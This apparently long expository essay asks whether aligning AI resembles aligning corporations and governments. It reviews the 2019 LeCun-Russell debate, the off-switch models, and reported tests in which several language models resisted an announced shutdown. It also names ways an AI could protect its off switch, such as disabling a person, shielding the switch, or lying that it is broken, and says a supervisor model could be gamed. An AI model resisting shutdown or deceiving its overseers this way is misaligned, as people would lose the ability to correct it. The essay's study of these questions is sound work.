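# Whether Aligning Advanced AI Is a New Problem or an Extension of Aligning Companies and Governments

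## What is being compared, and who compares it

AI alignment is the task of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue what the people they serve want. Companies and governments pose a similar problem. People set them up to supply goods, keep order or raise living standards, but they often pursue other goals at those people's expense. Computer scientists, novelists and others disagree about whether this similarity makes AI alignment a familiar problem, and whether that should reassure anyone.

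Purdue Pharma, the American maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, is one corporate example. Patients and doctors wanted pain relief at a risk they understood, but Purdue earned revenue from each prescription whether or not the patient became addicted. *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023), recounts that Purdue marketed the drug as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings they had planned for prescribing doctors. Purdue was eventually penalized, but by then most of the damage had happened.

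One example involving machines is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Engineers give such an algorithm a number to raise, often the click-through rate (the share of displayed items that users click), in the hope that people click on what they value. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes algorithms that learn to raise clicks by manipulating users' preferences. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because a program that adjusts itself to get more clicks keeps whatever produces them, including changes in the user. Empirical evidence is needed to establish how much such programs have changed what people want, and Russell's claim that the results for democracy are disastrous needs more support than the mechanism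 alone.

### Terms

*Alignment*, for a machine, a company or a government, means the match between what the entity pursues and what the people it should serve want. This is broader than obedience, since an entity that follows a badly chosen instruction exactly is still misaligned. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, describes the problem more narrowly, as making sure that AIs "will behave according to our instructions".

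An *objective* is what people build, train or pay a system or organisation to bring about. Purdue's was profit from sales and the algorithm's was clicks. Each was also a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something people want but cannot easily measure. An *instrumental goal* is one that an entity pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. The usual example for a machine is staying switched on, because it cannot pursue its other goals while it is off.

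An *externality* is a harm or benefit to others that does not enter the decision-maker's own accounts. Factory smoke harms the neighbours but costs the factory nothing until a government charges for it. In a 2019 Facebook discussion, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell said that economists who talk about externalities are making essentially his point, that a system optimising an objective damages whatever the objective omits. He added that governments can measure and tax pollution, but nobody knows how to put a price on the manipulation of people's preferences.

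Economists call the party that delegates a task the *principal* and the party that carries it out the *agent*, and study what happens when their interests differ, as those of shareholders and managers may. The two parties usually have to rely on an *incomplete contract*, an agreement that does not say what to do in every situation. An objective written for a machine has the same kind of gaps. AI researchers use the word "agent" more broadly. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, and applies the term to humans, robots, corporations, nations and thermostats. This definition puts companies and machines in the same class, but the class is so broad that belonging to it does little to show that they pose the same problem. In its current, narrower sense, an *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human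 direction.

### Structure, remedies and stakes

The question of whether AI alignment is a new problem can be about structure, remedies or stakes. The structural question is whether companies and machines fail by the same mechanism, in which a capable entity pursues a proxy for its intended goal. The question about remedies is whether the laws, fines, elections and dismissals that restrain institutions to some degree would also restrain an AI system, or whether engineers have better tools. The question about stakes is whether an AI failure would do as much damage as an institutional one and leave the same chance of recovery.

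A yes to one of these does not imply a yes to the others. A fine works on a company because the company needs money, and a prison sentence works because directors have lives outside the office. Neither fact follows from the structure of the problem, so a machine could be misaligned in the same way as a company and be unaffected by a fine. A machine can also be easier to correct, since a programmer can rewrite a program's objective but a legislator cannot rewrite a director's wishes. On the stakes, Bengio remarked in the 2019 debate that the harm from a mistake stayed limited and local while the misaligned parties were "just weak humans". He thought that more powerful tools and organisations can more easily exploit a misalignment, do more harm by it, and leave less time to react.

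### Four positions

Yann LeCun, who was then working on AI at Facebook, holds that the problem is old and therefore manageable. In the same discussion, he wrote that societies have used law for millennia to set objectives for "super-human entities" such as companies and governments. He argued that machines will be much easier because engineers will be able to modify their objectives directly, whereas law can only influence people through punishments and rewards, without directly changing their underlying motives. He conceded that efforts to correct companies and governments occasionally fail, and he called that failure a more immediate existential threat than AI.

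Three other writers make that threat their main subject. The novelist Charles Stross (2017), in a keynote to the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig, called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Their stated goals vary from electric cars to beer to life insurance, but they all share the instrumental goal of earning revenue, because a company without it goes bust or is taken over by a larger one. Companies mostly earn revenue by doing what they say they do, but sometimes they do it by trying to change the rules they operate under. Stross compares them with the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them. He adds that real companies, unlike the maximiser, have several goals at once, including those of whoever is in charge.

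Regulators are supposed to keep companies in check, and Stross describes two ways they fail. In regulatory capture, an agency hires experts from the industry it oversees, because few other people understand the technology, and they then help their former colleagues. In regulatory lag, the rules arrive after the technology has moved on. His example is the European Union's requirement that websites warn visitors about cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise and track them. He thinks it would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but it took effect in 2011, when tracking methods that needed no cookies were already widespread. Stross expected the law to do even worse against AI that changes faster than companies do, so his talk is also a warning about machines, although he saw little evidence at the time that self-directed AI was coming.

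Ted Chiang, also a science-fiction writer, begins *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), published the same month, with Elon Musk's story of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. He argues that such a machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its course of action is a good idea, and that corporations lack it too. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it and trains them to accept the market's judgement of what is good in place of their own. Chiang is far more worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a machine becoming self-aware. In his account, these companies escaped antitrust scrutiny because they did not raise prices for consumers.

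Chiang also took the likeness between companies and AI as a reason to doubt the danger from AI. He wrote that technologists fear it because they cannot see moderation as a virtue. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) agreed that companies and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers and should be expected to share some faults. But he argued that this likeness is no reason to dismiss the danger, just as the existence of stars, which fusion power plants resemble, is no reason to think that fusion plants will never work. Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang's subject was capitalism and that he had no need to settle anything about AI. That is a fair defence of most of the essay, but Alexander is right that the psychology of the people who fear AI does not show that there is no threat.

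O'Reilly explains that the people inside a company often fail to restrain it because companies pay executives and board members in stock options. The humans who are meant to govern the machine therefore have, as he puts it, the same reward function as the machine. Attempts to add environmental and social aims have had limited effect while the "master objective" of profit stays in place. O'Reilly and Stross disagree about profit, though neither remarks on it. O'Reilly thinks profit has become the final goal and ought to be an instrumental one, like petrol on a car journey. Stross thinks revenue is already instrumental and that this is the source of the problem, since any company needs revenue whatever its final goal. If Stross is right, a company with a nobler mission statement would face the same pressure to seek revenue. O'Reilly's more durable point is that companies create and run AI systems,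 which he expects to inherit the companies' objectives. If they do, it makes little sense to argue over whether the company or the AI is the real danger.

Russell and Bengio agree that the structure of the problem is old, but they draw the opposite conclusion from LeCun's. Russell (2019) applies one model to autopilots that minimise deviations from level flight, retailers that choose store locations to maximise shareholder return, and governments that make policy to accelerate GDP growth. In each case, someone sets an objective and a system pursues it. A wrong objective does limited harm while the system is weak, but a great deal once the system is more intelligent than the people who set the objective. Russell's favourite institutional example is the fossil-fuel industry, which he described as a machine with human components in a Financial Times column carried by the NZ Herald.

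Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) develops the comparison in more detail. Society wants companies to supply useful goods and services without doing harm, but it cannot easily enforce an instruction that vague, so it tells them to maximise profit within the law instead. Companies then look for loopholes that let them follow the letter of the instruction while defeating its purpose, and a more powerful company is likely to find more of them. Some companies also break the law, for example by polluting illegally when the fine is smaller than the profit. A company may also lobby for laws that suit it. Bengio compares this to a laboratory animal that keeps pressing a lever wired to its own pleasure centre, because the company is altering the measure meant to guide it. He then asks the reader to imagine AI systems that are smarter than the largest companies and don't need people to carry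 out their actions. Unlike Stross six years earlier, Bengio could point to a first step towards such systems, Auto-GPT, a program that turned a language model into a system that pursues goals.

More recently, Bengio and Russell have both treated institutions as part of the cause. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports Bengio's claim that technology companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own. At a summit in New Delhi, Russell called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with every human life (Fortune, 2026). If they are right, a badly aligned AI would come from a badly aligned company that a government failed to correct.

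Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, thinks the comparison is misleading. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a website that published much of his writing on alignment, explains why. Companies consist of people, and even a tobacco company's employees would not agree to be turned into paperclips. An executive may also pass up a profit out of fear of personal liability. Every company also faces rivals of equal size, governments, trading partners and a public with opinions, all of them people who think as fast as its managers do. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might have none of these constraints. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, accepts part of the comparison but stresses that companies react slowly, which gives governments time to deal with them.

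The entry also raises logical objections to two of the other positions. The first, that superintelligent machines are no more dangerous than companies, treats anything with a precedent as harmless. The second, that companies are the real danger, changes the subject unless one has first shown that the machines are harmless or unlikely. Neither objection applies to Russell and Bengio, who use companies as a lower bound on the trouble to expect.

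The claim about people is more open to challenge. Alexander observed that Facebook consists entirely of humans who know that offline friendships matter, and that the company has no incentive to use what they know. O'Reilly's point about stock options supports the same challenge. Employees can be relied on to balk at being killed, but their record is much weaker when the harm falls on strangers. Arbital itself cites the tobacco companies as having behaved psychopathically, which makes it hard to have much confidence in employees' restraint. Only actual cases can show how much the people in an institution restrain it.

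### What to ask of each case

A writer can use a company, a state or an AI system that went wrong to support any of the four positions by picking the right details. Asking the same four questions about each case makes this harder.

1. How did the objective diverge from what people wanted? It may have been wrong from the start, or it may have been a fair proxy until someone pursued it too hard.
2. Who could see the divergence? Staff who notice a harm can refuse to take part or tell the press, and that possibility carries much of Yudkowsky's argument. A harm that nobody inside or outside can observe gives no one a reason to act.
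3. What corrected it, and how long did that take? *Correction* means a change in an entity's objective or conduct after a harm has appeared, and *correction time* runs from the first knowledge of the harm to a correction that works. A penalty does not stop the clock by itself. Purdue had paid its price by 2023, when O’Reilly wrote that the opioid epidemic was raging unabated.
4. Would the remedy work on an AI system? Disgrace and prison need a person to fear them. A new objective needs someone with the access and the skill to install it, and a system that does not prevent them.

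## The 2019 exchange between Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell

The exchange began as an argument about killer robots and later turned to companies and governments. On 26 September 2019, LeCun and Tony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* on Scientific American's blog network. They argued that people expect intelligent machines to seek power because intelligence and social dominance went together in primate evolution. In their view, intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but it does not supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured the ones that tried to survive. AI systems did not evolve this way, so LeCun and Zador expected them to pursue whatever goals people set.

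LeCun and Zador concluded, partly from evidence about animals, that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador worried more about AI weapons, lost jobs and growing inequality than about an accidental takeover. Their argument addresses the danger of a machine with an inborn drive for power, but not that of a machine that seeks power because it helps with some ordinary task.

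Elliot Olds pointed out this gap in a comment on LeCun's Facebook post of the article. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, he wrote, would resist being shut down because that would interfere with its goal, and would seek power because power would help it earn more. Russell, Bengio, Zador and several others joined in, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their comments. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

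### The coffee robot

Russell replied to Olds with the example of a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. He described it as a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, each action leads to new situations with certain probabilities, and some situations carry a reward. The best plan has the highest expected reward, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities.

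Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise. There is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off before it arrives, and it has a button that disables that person. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1.00 if it presses it. A program that maximises expected reward will therefore press the button. It would do the same if the chance of a shutdown were one in a million, because it picks the option with the higher expected reward however small the difference. The robot disables the person because it cannot deliver coffee when it is off, not because it feels hatred or has a survival instinct.

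Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five reasons not to worry. The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Only very stupid designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and only incompetent ones would leave out a way to add more safeguards later. Any machine can be physically attacked, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. Finally, a second machine built solely to neutralise the first would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

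The safeguard matters most, and it works in the example. If the designers subtract a penalty of 0.02 from the robot's reward for pressing the button, pressing yields 0.98 and leaving the button alone still yields 0.99, so the robot leaves it alone. Any penalty above 0.01 has this effect. LeCun compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. The warning is true, but he saw no reason anyone would leave out the brakes.

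LeCun's point about the delivered coffee holds only for an errand that ends. If the robot brings a cup every morning for a thousand mornings, with a 1% chance each morning that someone switches it off for good, it can expect to deliver only about 99 cups. Disabling everyone who might switch it off raises the number to 1,000, so the penalty for disabling them has to exceed the value of about 901 cups. A designer planning for a single errand would have set the penalty far too low. Olds's stock-trading AI, which can always make more money, is in the same position as the robot with a thousand errands.

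Zador questioned whether pressing the button was the best plan. People might retaliate against a robot that attacks someone, or build protector robots to stop it. If pressing the button carried a 5% chance of retaliation that prevented the delivery, the expected reward would be only 0.95, and the robot would do better to leave the person alone. Russell answered that his plan was the best one in the model as he had defined it. He likened Zador's objection to denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell was right about his model, but Zador was asking how well the model fits the world, which can't be settled by calculations within the model.

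Zador added that an all-powerful robot would not need to hurt anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. The forcefield example shows that penalizing one way of protecting the switch leaves others open. A robot penalized for disabling the person could still build a shield, and if shields were penalized too, it could still hide or tell the person that the switch is broken. Richard Mallah, another participant, wrote that there are too many such caveats to add each one to an objective, and that businesses have strong reasons to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and building it into the machine.

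Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than Russell, asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. Russell said that engineers do it all the time. One of his examples was photo-labelling software, which engineers train to make as few errors as possible. In 2015, Google had to apologise after its software labelled two Black people as gorillas. The engineers were not stupid and did not want this result, but they had used the standard objective for the task, which treats every error as equally bad even though some are worse than others.

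The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) defends a position close to LeCun's in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He points out that a machine may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on may help with one goal and conflict with another, so nobody can predict that the machine will resist a shutdown without knowing all its goals and their weights. The prediction is even harder to support when the machine is about to cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would frustrate many of the goals it might have. This weakens Russell's claim that any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself, since other goals may outweigh that reason. It does not show that designers will succeed in giving a machine the right goals with the right weights, which Russell and Mallah doubted.

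Researchers can now test something like the coffee robot with language models. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. The researchers then added an instruction to comply with the shutdown, which is roughly LeCun's safeguard. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that the shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

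A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how they should shut themselves down. Thorstad reasonably takes these results as evidence that clear requests mostly work, and notes that the test involved no significant harm and only one kind of task. But the first wording of the safeguard failed badly in one model, and the researchers could improve it only because they were watching a harmless test. That fits both LeCun's view that people can add safeguards as problems appear and Mallah's view that people will not think of every safeguard beforehand.

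### LeCun's case from law

Bengio then tried to sum up the dispute as a question of whether people can handle the problem of misaligned values. LeCun replied that they have done so for millennia. Parents correct their children's inborn values by teaching them how to behave. Laws do the same for adults by attaching punishments to things they might otherwise do. A thief still wants the goods, but not stealing becomes an instrumental goal for anyone who wants to stay out of prison. The desire for social acceptance has a similar effect. LeCun thought laws also correct companies and governments this way.

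LeCun accepted most of what Russell had said about proxies. He wrote that contracts, regulations and laws together act as an objective function, the formula that a system maximises, but are only proxies for what a society wants. Since societies are complex and conditions change, people have to be able to revise these rules when they find loopholes or unforeseen harms. He therefore regarded Russell's examples as problems of law, economics and ethics that are not specific to AI.

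LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct than companies because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly, while a law acts on a company only from outside. He also wanted part of an autonomous machine's objective to be trainable, so that its handlers could teach it to behave without rewriting code. Researchers can now test whether trained systems give up their old goals this readily.

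LeCun had argued earlier in the thread that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than inborn ones, citing orangutans, which are intelligent but solitary and show little interest in dominating each other. If he is right, law is a weak tool, because it relies on instrumental goals such as avoiding punishment. This supports his view that machines will be easier to correct than companies. The argument is less reassuring about the coffee robot, because a program that maximises a number has no weak drives and will pursue an instrumental goal even if doing so adds only 0.01 to its score.

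LeCun concedes that the correction of companies and governments sometimes fails, and that this is a more immediate existential threat than AI. This concession weakens his argument. If the oldest and most practised form of alignment still fails badly enough to threaten human existence, long familiarity with the problem is a poor reason for confidence. LeCun could answer that institutions fail because laws cannot change their motives, whereas engineers can change a machine's objective. His optimism would then rest entirely on that claim about engineers, and the millennia of experience with law would add little support.

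It also matters who can modify the system. LeCun's main example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and, later, time spent in the app. Russell replied that Facebook had done what LeCun said only extremely stupid designers would do, by putting the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He thought it fortunate that Facebook could reset the objective, but said the public could not switch the system off because a company built to maximise profit ran it. Facebook's engineers could change the program in the way LeCun described. Outsiders had to influence the company first, through law, publicity or a boycott, the indirect methods that LeCun considered much harder.

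LeCun expected mistakes along the way, as with any new technology. Early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and engineers fixed both. He thought existential threats were different because someone would have to design them explicitly. Russell had criticised a similar argument in IEEE Spectrum, the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that the safety culture of advanced societies will remove any serious risk from AI. Russell wrote that a safety culture consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them. The jetliner comparison is also limited because engineers and regulators could learn from each crash and improve other aircraft, while a failure on the scale Russell had in mind might leave no one to learn from it.

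Bengio raised the possibility that future AI systems could outwit people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one, the generator, produces outputs such as images and the other, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who had helped to develop these networks, replied that learned judges like the discriminator tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator keeps optimising against it, the generator ends up producing a single kind of output that scores well. An AI supervisor would therefore be another proxy, which a strong enough system could learn to satisfy without doing what people want.

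LeCun had also proposed defensive machines that would act against rogue AI systems. Bengio understood Russell to fear that these would make things worse, because they would have weapons and could be misaligned themselves. LeCun said they would resemble a police force more than an army and would have authority only over other AI systems. Human societies need courts, budgets and elections to keep their police in check, but nobody in the thread discussed who or what would keep the machines in check.

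LeCun's underlying objection was that the discussion was premature. He wrote that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without reference to that objective. He said that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019), a report on the debate, placed this remark at the top. Russell thought the danger could be recognised without knowing the design, because if a fixed objective leaves something out, the omission becomes more dangerous as the system gets better at maximising that objective. LeCun's remark is also out of date, since the models in the shutdown tests ran commands on a computer and some found ways around the script.

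### Russell's case for uncertain objectives

Russell agreed with LeCun that companies and machines are comparable, but used the comparison to argue against him. He described companies as maximisers of a fixed objective, profit, an idea he credited to the inventor Danny Hillis. LeCun had claimed that existential threats need explicit design, and Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. People had created companies for other purposes, he argued, and the fossil-fuel companies then outwitted the rest of the human race. He cited externalities such as pollution as existing examples of the harm that badly specified objectives cause.

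The word "fixed" is open to dispute. LeCun had just argued that laws and regulations are part of a company's objective and that legislators keep changing them. A pollution tax changes what a profitable company does, even if profit remains its goal. Russell accepted that taxes and fines can correct this kind of harm "unless the offender is too powerful". How fixed a company's objective is therefore depends on how much influence the company has over the people who write the rules, and one that can block the tax is much closer to Russell's description than one that cannot.

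Russell proposed that people stop building machines with fixed objectives, an approach he called the standard model of AI. He said a machine should instead try to achieve what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, explains why such a machine would let people switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an act. It can carry out the act at once, bypassing human control, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off or let it go ahead. The robot wants the result that is best for the human but doesn't know how much the act is worth to her.

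Suppose the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Each choice then has the following expected value.

| The robot's choice | Result if the act is worth +10 | Result if the act is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the act and let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

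The robot does best by waiting, because the human allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Unlike the coffee robot, it gains from leaving the off switch working, and it needs no penalty for interfering with the switch. Switching itself off would lose the expected benefit from the good cases, here 0.6 × 10 = 6. Acting without asking would risk the expected harm from the bad cases, here 0.4 × 20 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that, with a fully rational human, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is the smaller of these two amounts. The advantage is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad results.

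The calculation assumes that the human knows what the act is worth to her and decides accordingly. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the value of waiting in the example falls from 6 to 6 − 14*e*. Once she is wrong more than about 43% of the time, that value is negative and the robot does better to switch itself off. A more confident robot stops waiting at a much lower error rate. If the act is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01, acting at once yields 9.7 and waiting for a perfect human yields 9.9. If the human is wrong 5% of the time, waiting yields only about 9.4, so the robot will act without waiting for her.

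Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. People would not want the car to offer the child a big red off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler cannot judge whether something is wrong with the driving. But a very capable machine might regard adults in much the same way. The proposal keeps people in control only as long as the machine is unsure of what they want and believes they are good judges of it.

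Designers cannot fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. A robot that knows nothing about what people want cannot choose which acts to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more options. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know, and only then decide whether to act. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues, who extended the model to cases where the human and the robot have different information. In those cases, even a robot that wants exactly what the human wants may resist shutdown, because it may know something that she does not.

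The paper also compares its robot with an employee. In the economic theory of principals and agents, employees have their own interests, and the employer uses wages and bonuses to bring those interests closer to the company's. A robot has no prior interests. It becomes misaligned because nobody can write down a reward that gives the right result in every situation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call directly analogous to the incomplete contract. Robot designers would therefore face only one of the employer's two problems. This agrees with LeCun's view that machines start with an advantage, but it locates the remaining difficulty in incomplete instructions, which he had thought easy to repair.

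In his later essay, Russell listed several problems that he had not solved. People do not always act on their preferences, so a machine that watched someone lose a chess game might conclude that she had wanted to lose. Preferences change over time, and a machine could make them easier to satisfy by gradually changing them itself. Russell observed that culture and propaganda already shape people's preferences to suit those in power. A machine that affects many people must also weigh their interests against each other, a problem that economists and moral philosophers have long studied. Many of these problems are therefore old ones that remain unsolved for institutions too.

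There has been some technical progress on what Russell calls assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it has to infer. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system, as the first scalable method for solving them. AssistanceZero helped Minecraft players in a setting with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A building task in a game is still far simpler than the preferences of a whole society, and the player has no reason to fear the assistant.

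### Bengio's argument from power

Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have far more control over a machine's objective than over another person's. He hoped that an objective learned from examples might handle unforeseen cases better than a legal system's fixed rules. He suggested treating companies the same way, by penalising them fiscally when they hurt the common good, even if they have broken no explicit law. This is about as close as law can get to Russell's uncertain objective. A company that could be penalised even when it followed the letter of the law would have a reason to ask before it acted, though it could also complain, with some justification, that it could not know the rules in advance.

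Bengio disagreed with LeCun about how much power matters. In his account of law, LeCun described misalignment as a constant nuisance that societies notice and repair. Bengio thought the nuisance grows with the power of whoever is misaligned. For instance, a small shopkeeper is unlikely to find an obscure gap in the tax code and would save little by using it, but a multinational company can pay specialists to find the gap, and the treasury then loses a lot of money.

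The damage can also happen too fast to repair. LeCun required only that people update objectives when bad effects emerge, which works if they can do so before the harm becomes serious or permanent. Bengio expected the warning time to shrink as power grows. He gave no figures for power or warning time, and he did not say how powerful an entity must become before updating fails. LeCun's policing machines would also weaken Bengio's argument if they grew in power along with the systems they watch. Bengio was more concerned that power would become concentrated, and he wanted to prevent any person, company or AI from having too much of it.

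He thought AI could be dangerous before it became superintelligent. A single person or company could release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed, and the power of AI would make existing conflicts between private interests and the common good more harmful. His examples included corruption and companies that lie to sell cigarettes or oil. Russell's proposal does not solve this problem. Russell later compared the problem to malware, which nobody has managed to stop, and admitted he was less hopeful about enforcing good designs than about finding them.

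Bengio also suggested that the two sides might demand different levels of safety. He guessed that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people could solve the alignment problem, while Russell was not satisfied with the remaining risk to humanity's existence. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.1% chance that everyone dies means eight million expected deaths, so someone could share LeCun's confidence and still think Russell's research worth funding. Bengio's figure was only an illustration, and neither LeCun nor Russell put a number on the risk in the thread.

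### Turner's criticism

Alex Turner was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence when the debate took place. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he later called the exchange "really, really confused" and thought it could mislead newcomers. He agreed with Russell and Bengio more often than not, but said LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. One was that people choose an AI's objective, so anyone who expects that objective to reward the pursuit of power needs to explain why. He also found a logical slip in the subtitle of the Scientific American article. Even if evolution produces a survival instinct, it does not follow that something that never evolved will lack one.

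Turner's main complaint was that nobody had identified the right question. Russell had shown that power-seeking is the best plan in one model, and Zador had answered that this plan is rare or unnatural. Turner thought they should have been estimating how likely it is that seeking power is the best way for an AI to achieve its objectives, given an environment that represents the real world and one's beliefs about what those objectives might be. This is a fair description of what went wrong between Russell and Zador. Turner put most of his detailed criticism in a separate document that is now lost, so it is difficult to judge his other objections.

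Other researchers have since tried to estimate something like this probability for shutdown. Thorstad describes a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who built on work by Turner and his colleagues. They assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions (assignments of a value to each state) that fit its training. The AI then faces an unfamiliar situation in which it can either shut down or move to a state that it can return to repeatedly. If shutting down is best under one reward function, swapping the values of those two states gives another under which a sufficiently patient AI does better by not shutting down. Every reward function that makes shutdown the best choice therefore has an equally likely counterpart that doesn't, and it has more such counterparts when there are more states the AI can return to.

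Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He writes that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one. Training also affects what a system does in situations similar to those it has encountered. He concludes that the theorem adds little evidence that AI systems would resist a shutdown when it matters. Turner's question is better than the ones the participants argued over, but answering it takes more than mathematics, because the answer depends on what AI systems learn.

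Turner also now thinks his review was wrong to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals. Reward adjusts the system during training, but the trained system need not be trying to obtain reward. If he is right, this is a problem for both sides of the 2019 debate, because Russell's coffee robot pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote down, and LeCun's remedy depends on changing that reward. LeCun had come close to the same point when he said that trained systems carry out their tasks without reference to the objective. He found this reassuring, but it also means that an engineer who wants to correct a trained system may have no stored objective to edit, and may have to retrain it and check what it has learned.

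### Where they agreed and where they parted

Near the end of the thread, LeCun listed points he thought he and Russell might agree on. He wrote that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to revise objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He added that it should be easy to train the minor parts of an objective through simple interaction, much as people teach children. Russell did not reply to the list, but his own arguments support most of it. He had objected to fixed objectives throughout and had proposed a machine that is uncertain about its objective and that people can correct by interacting with it.

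LeCun said their remaining disagreement was about the risk that someone might inadvertently build a system with a bad objective that nobody could change and enough power to threaten humanity. He considered this very unlikely, while Russell thought it would naturally happen if engineers kept building machines as they do now. They also disagreed about when to make corrections. LeCun was willing to wait until harm appears and then change the objective, as legislators do. Russell wanted a machine to ask before acting whenever it is unsure what people want, so that some correction comes before the harm.

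LeCun and Russell both used institutions as evidence. LeCun saw a long history of successful correction with occasional failures, while Russell pointed to the fossil-fuel industry, where he thought correction had failed for decades. Neither examined a range of cases, and one industry and one social network are too few to show whose reading is more accurate.

LeCun has since remained confident that humans will control intelligent machines. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he says that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but that "we will still be their boss" even if they are better at research than the scientists who use them. He compares this to the relationship between an academic supervisor and doctoral students, who may well be cleverer than the supervisor. Such a supervisor depends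 on students to report honestly and accept direction, and Russell had been asking whether a more capable machine would do the same.

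## Fossil-fuel companies and climate science

Russell's main example of an institution with a fixed objective is the fossil-fuel industry, which he said had outwitted the rest of the human race. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that the companies began planning for global warming five decades earlier, and that they lost the academic argument but won in the real world. He had just attended a meeting on technologies for cooling the planet, such as reflecting sunlight into space. Participants generally agreed that these were too dangerous to develop, because fossil-fuel companies would use their existence as another excuse to keep burning carbon.

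Russell is right only if the companies understood the harm, misled the public about it to protect their profits, and changed the course of emissions by doing so. There is good evidence of what one company knew and said, but it is much harder to establish how much its campaign affected emissions.

### What Exxon's scientists projected

In 1977, the Exxon scientist James Black showed the company's management committee a graph forecasting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Over the next 25 years, scientists at the company, which became ExxonMobil after merging with Mobil in 1999, produced or passed on many more forecasts.

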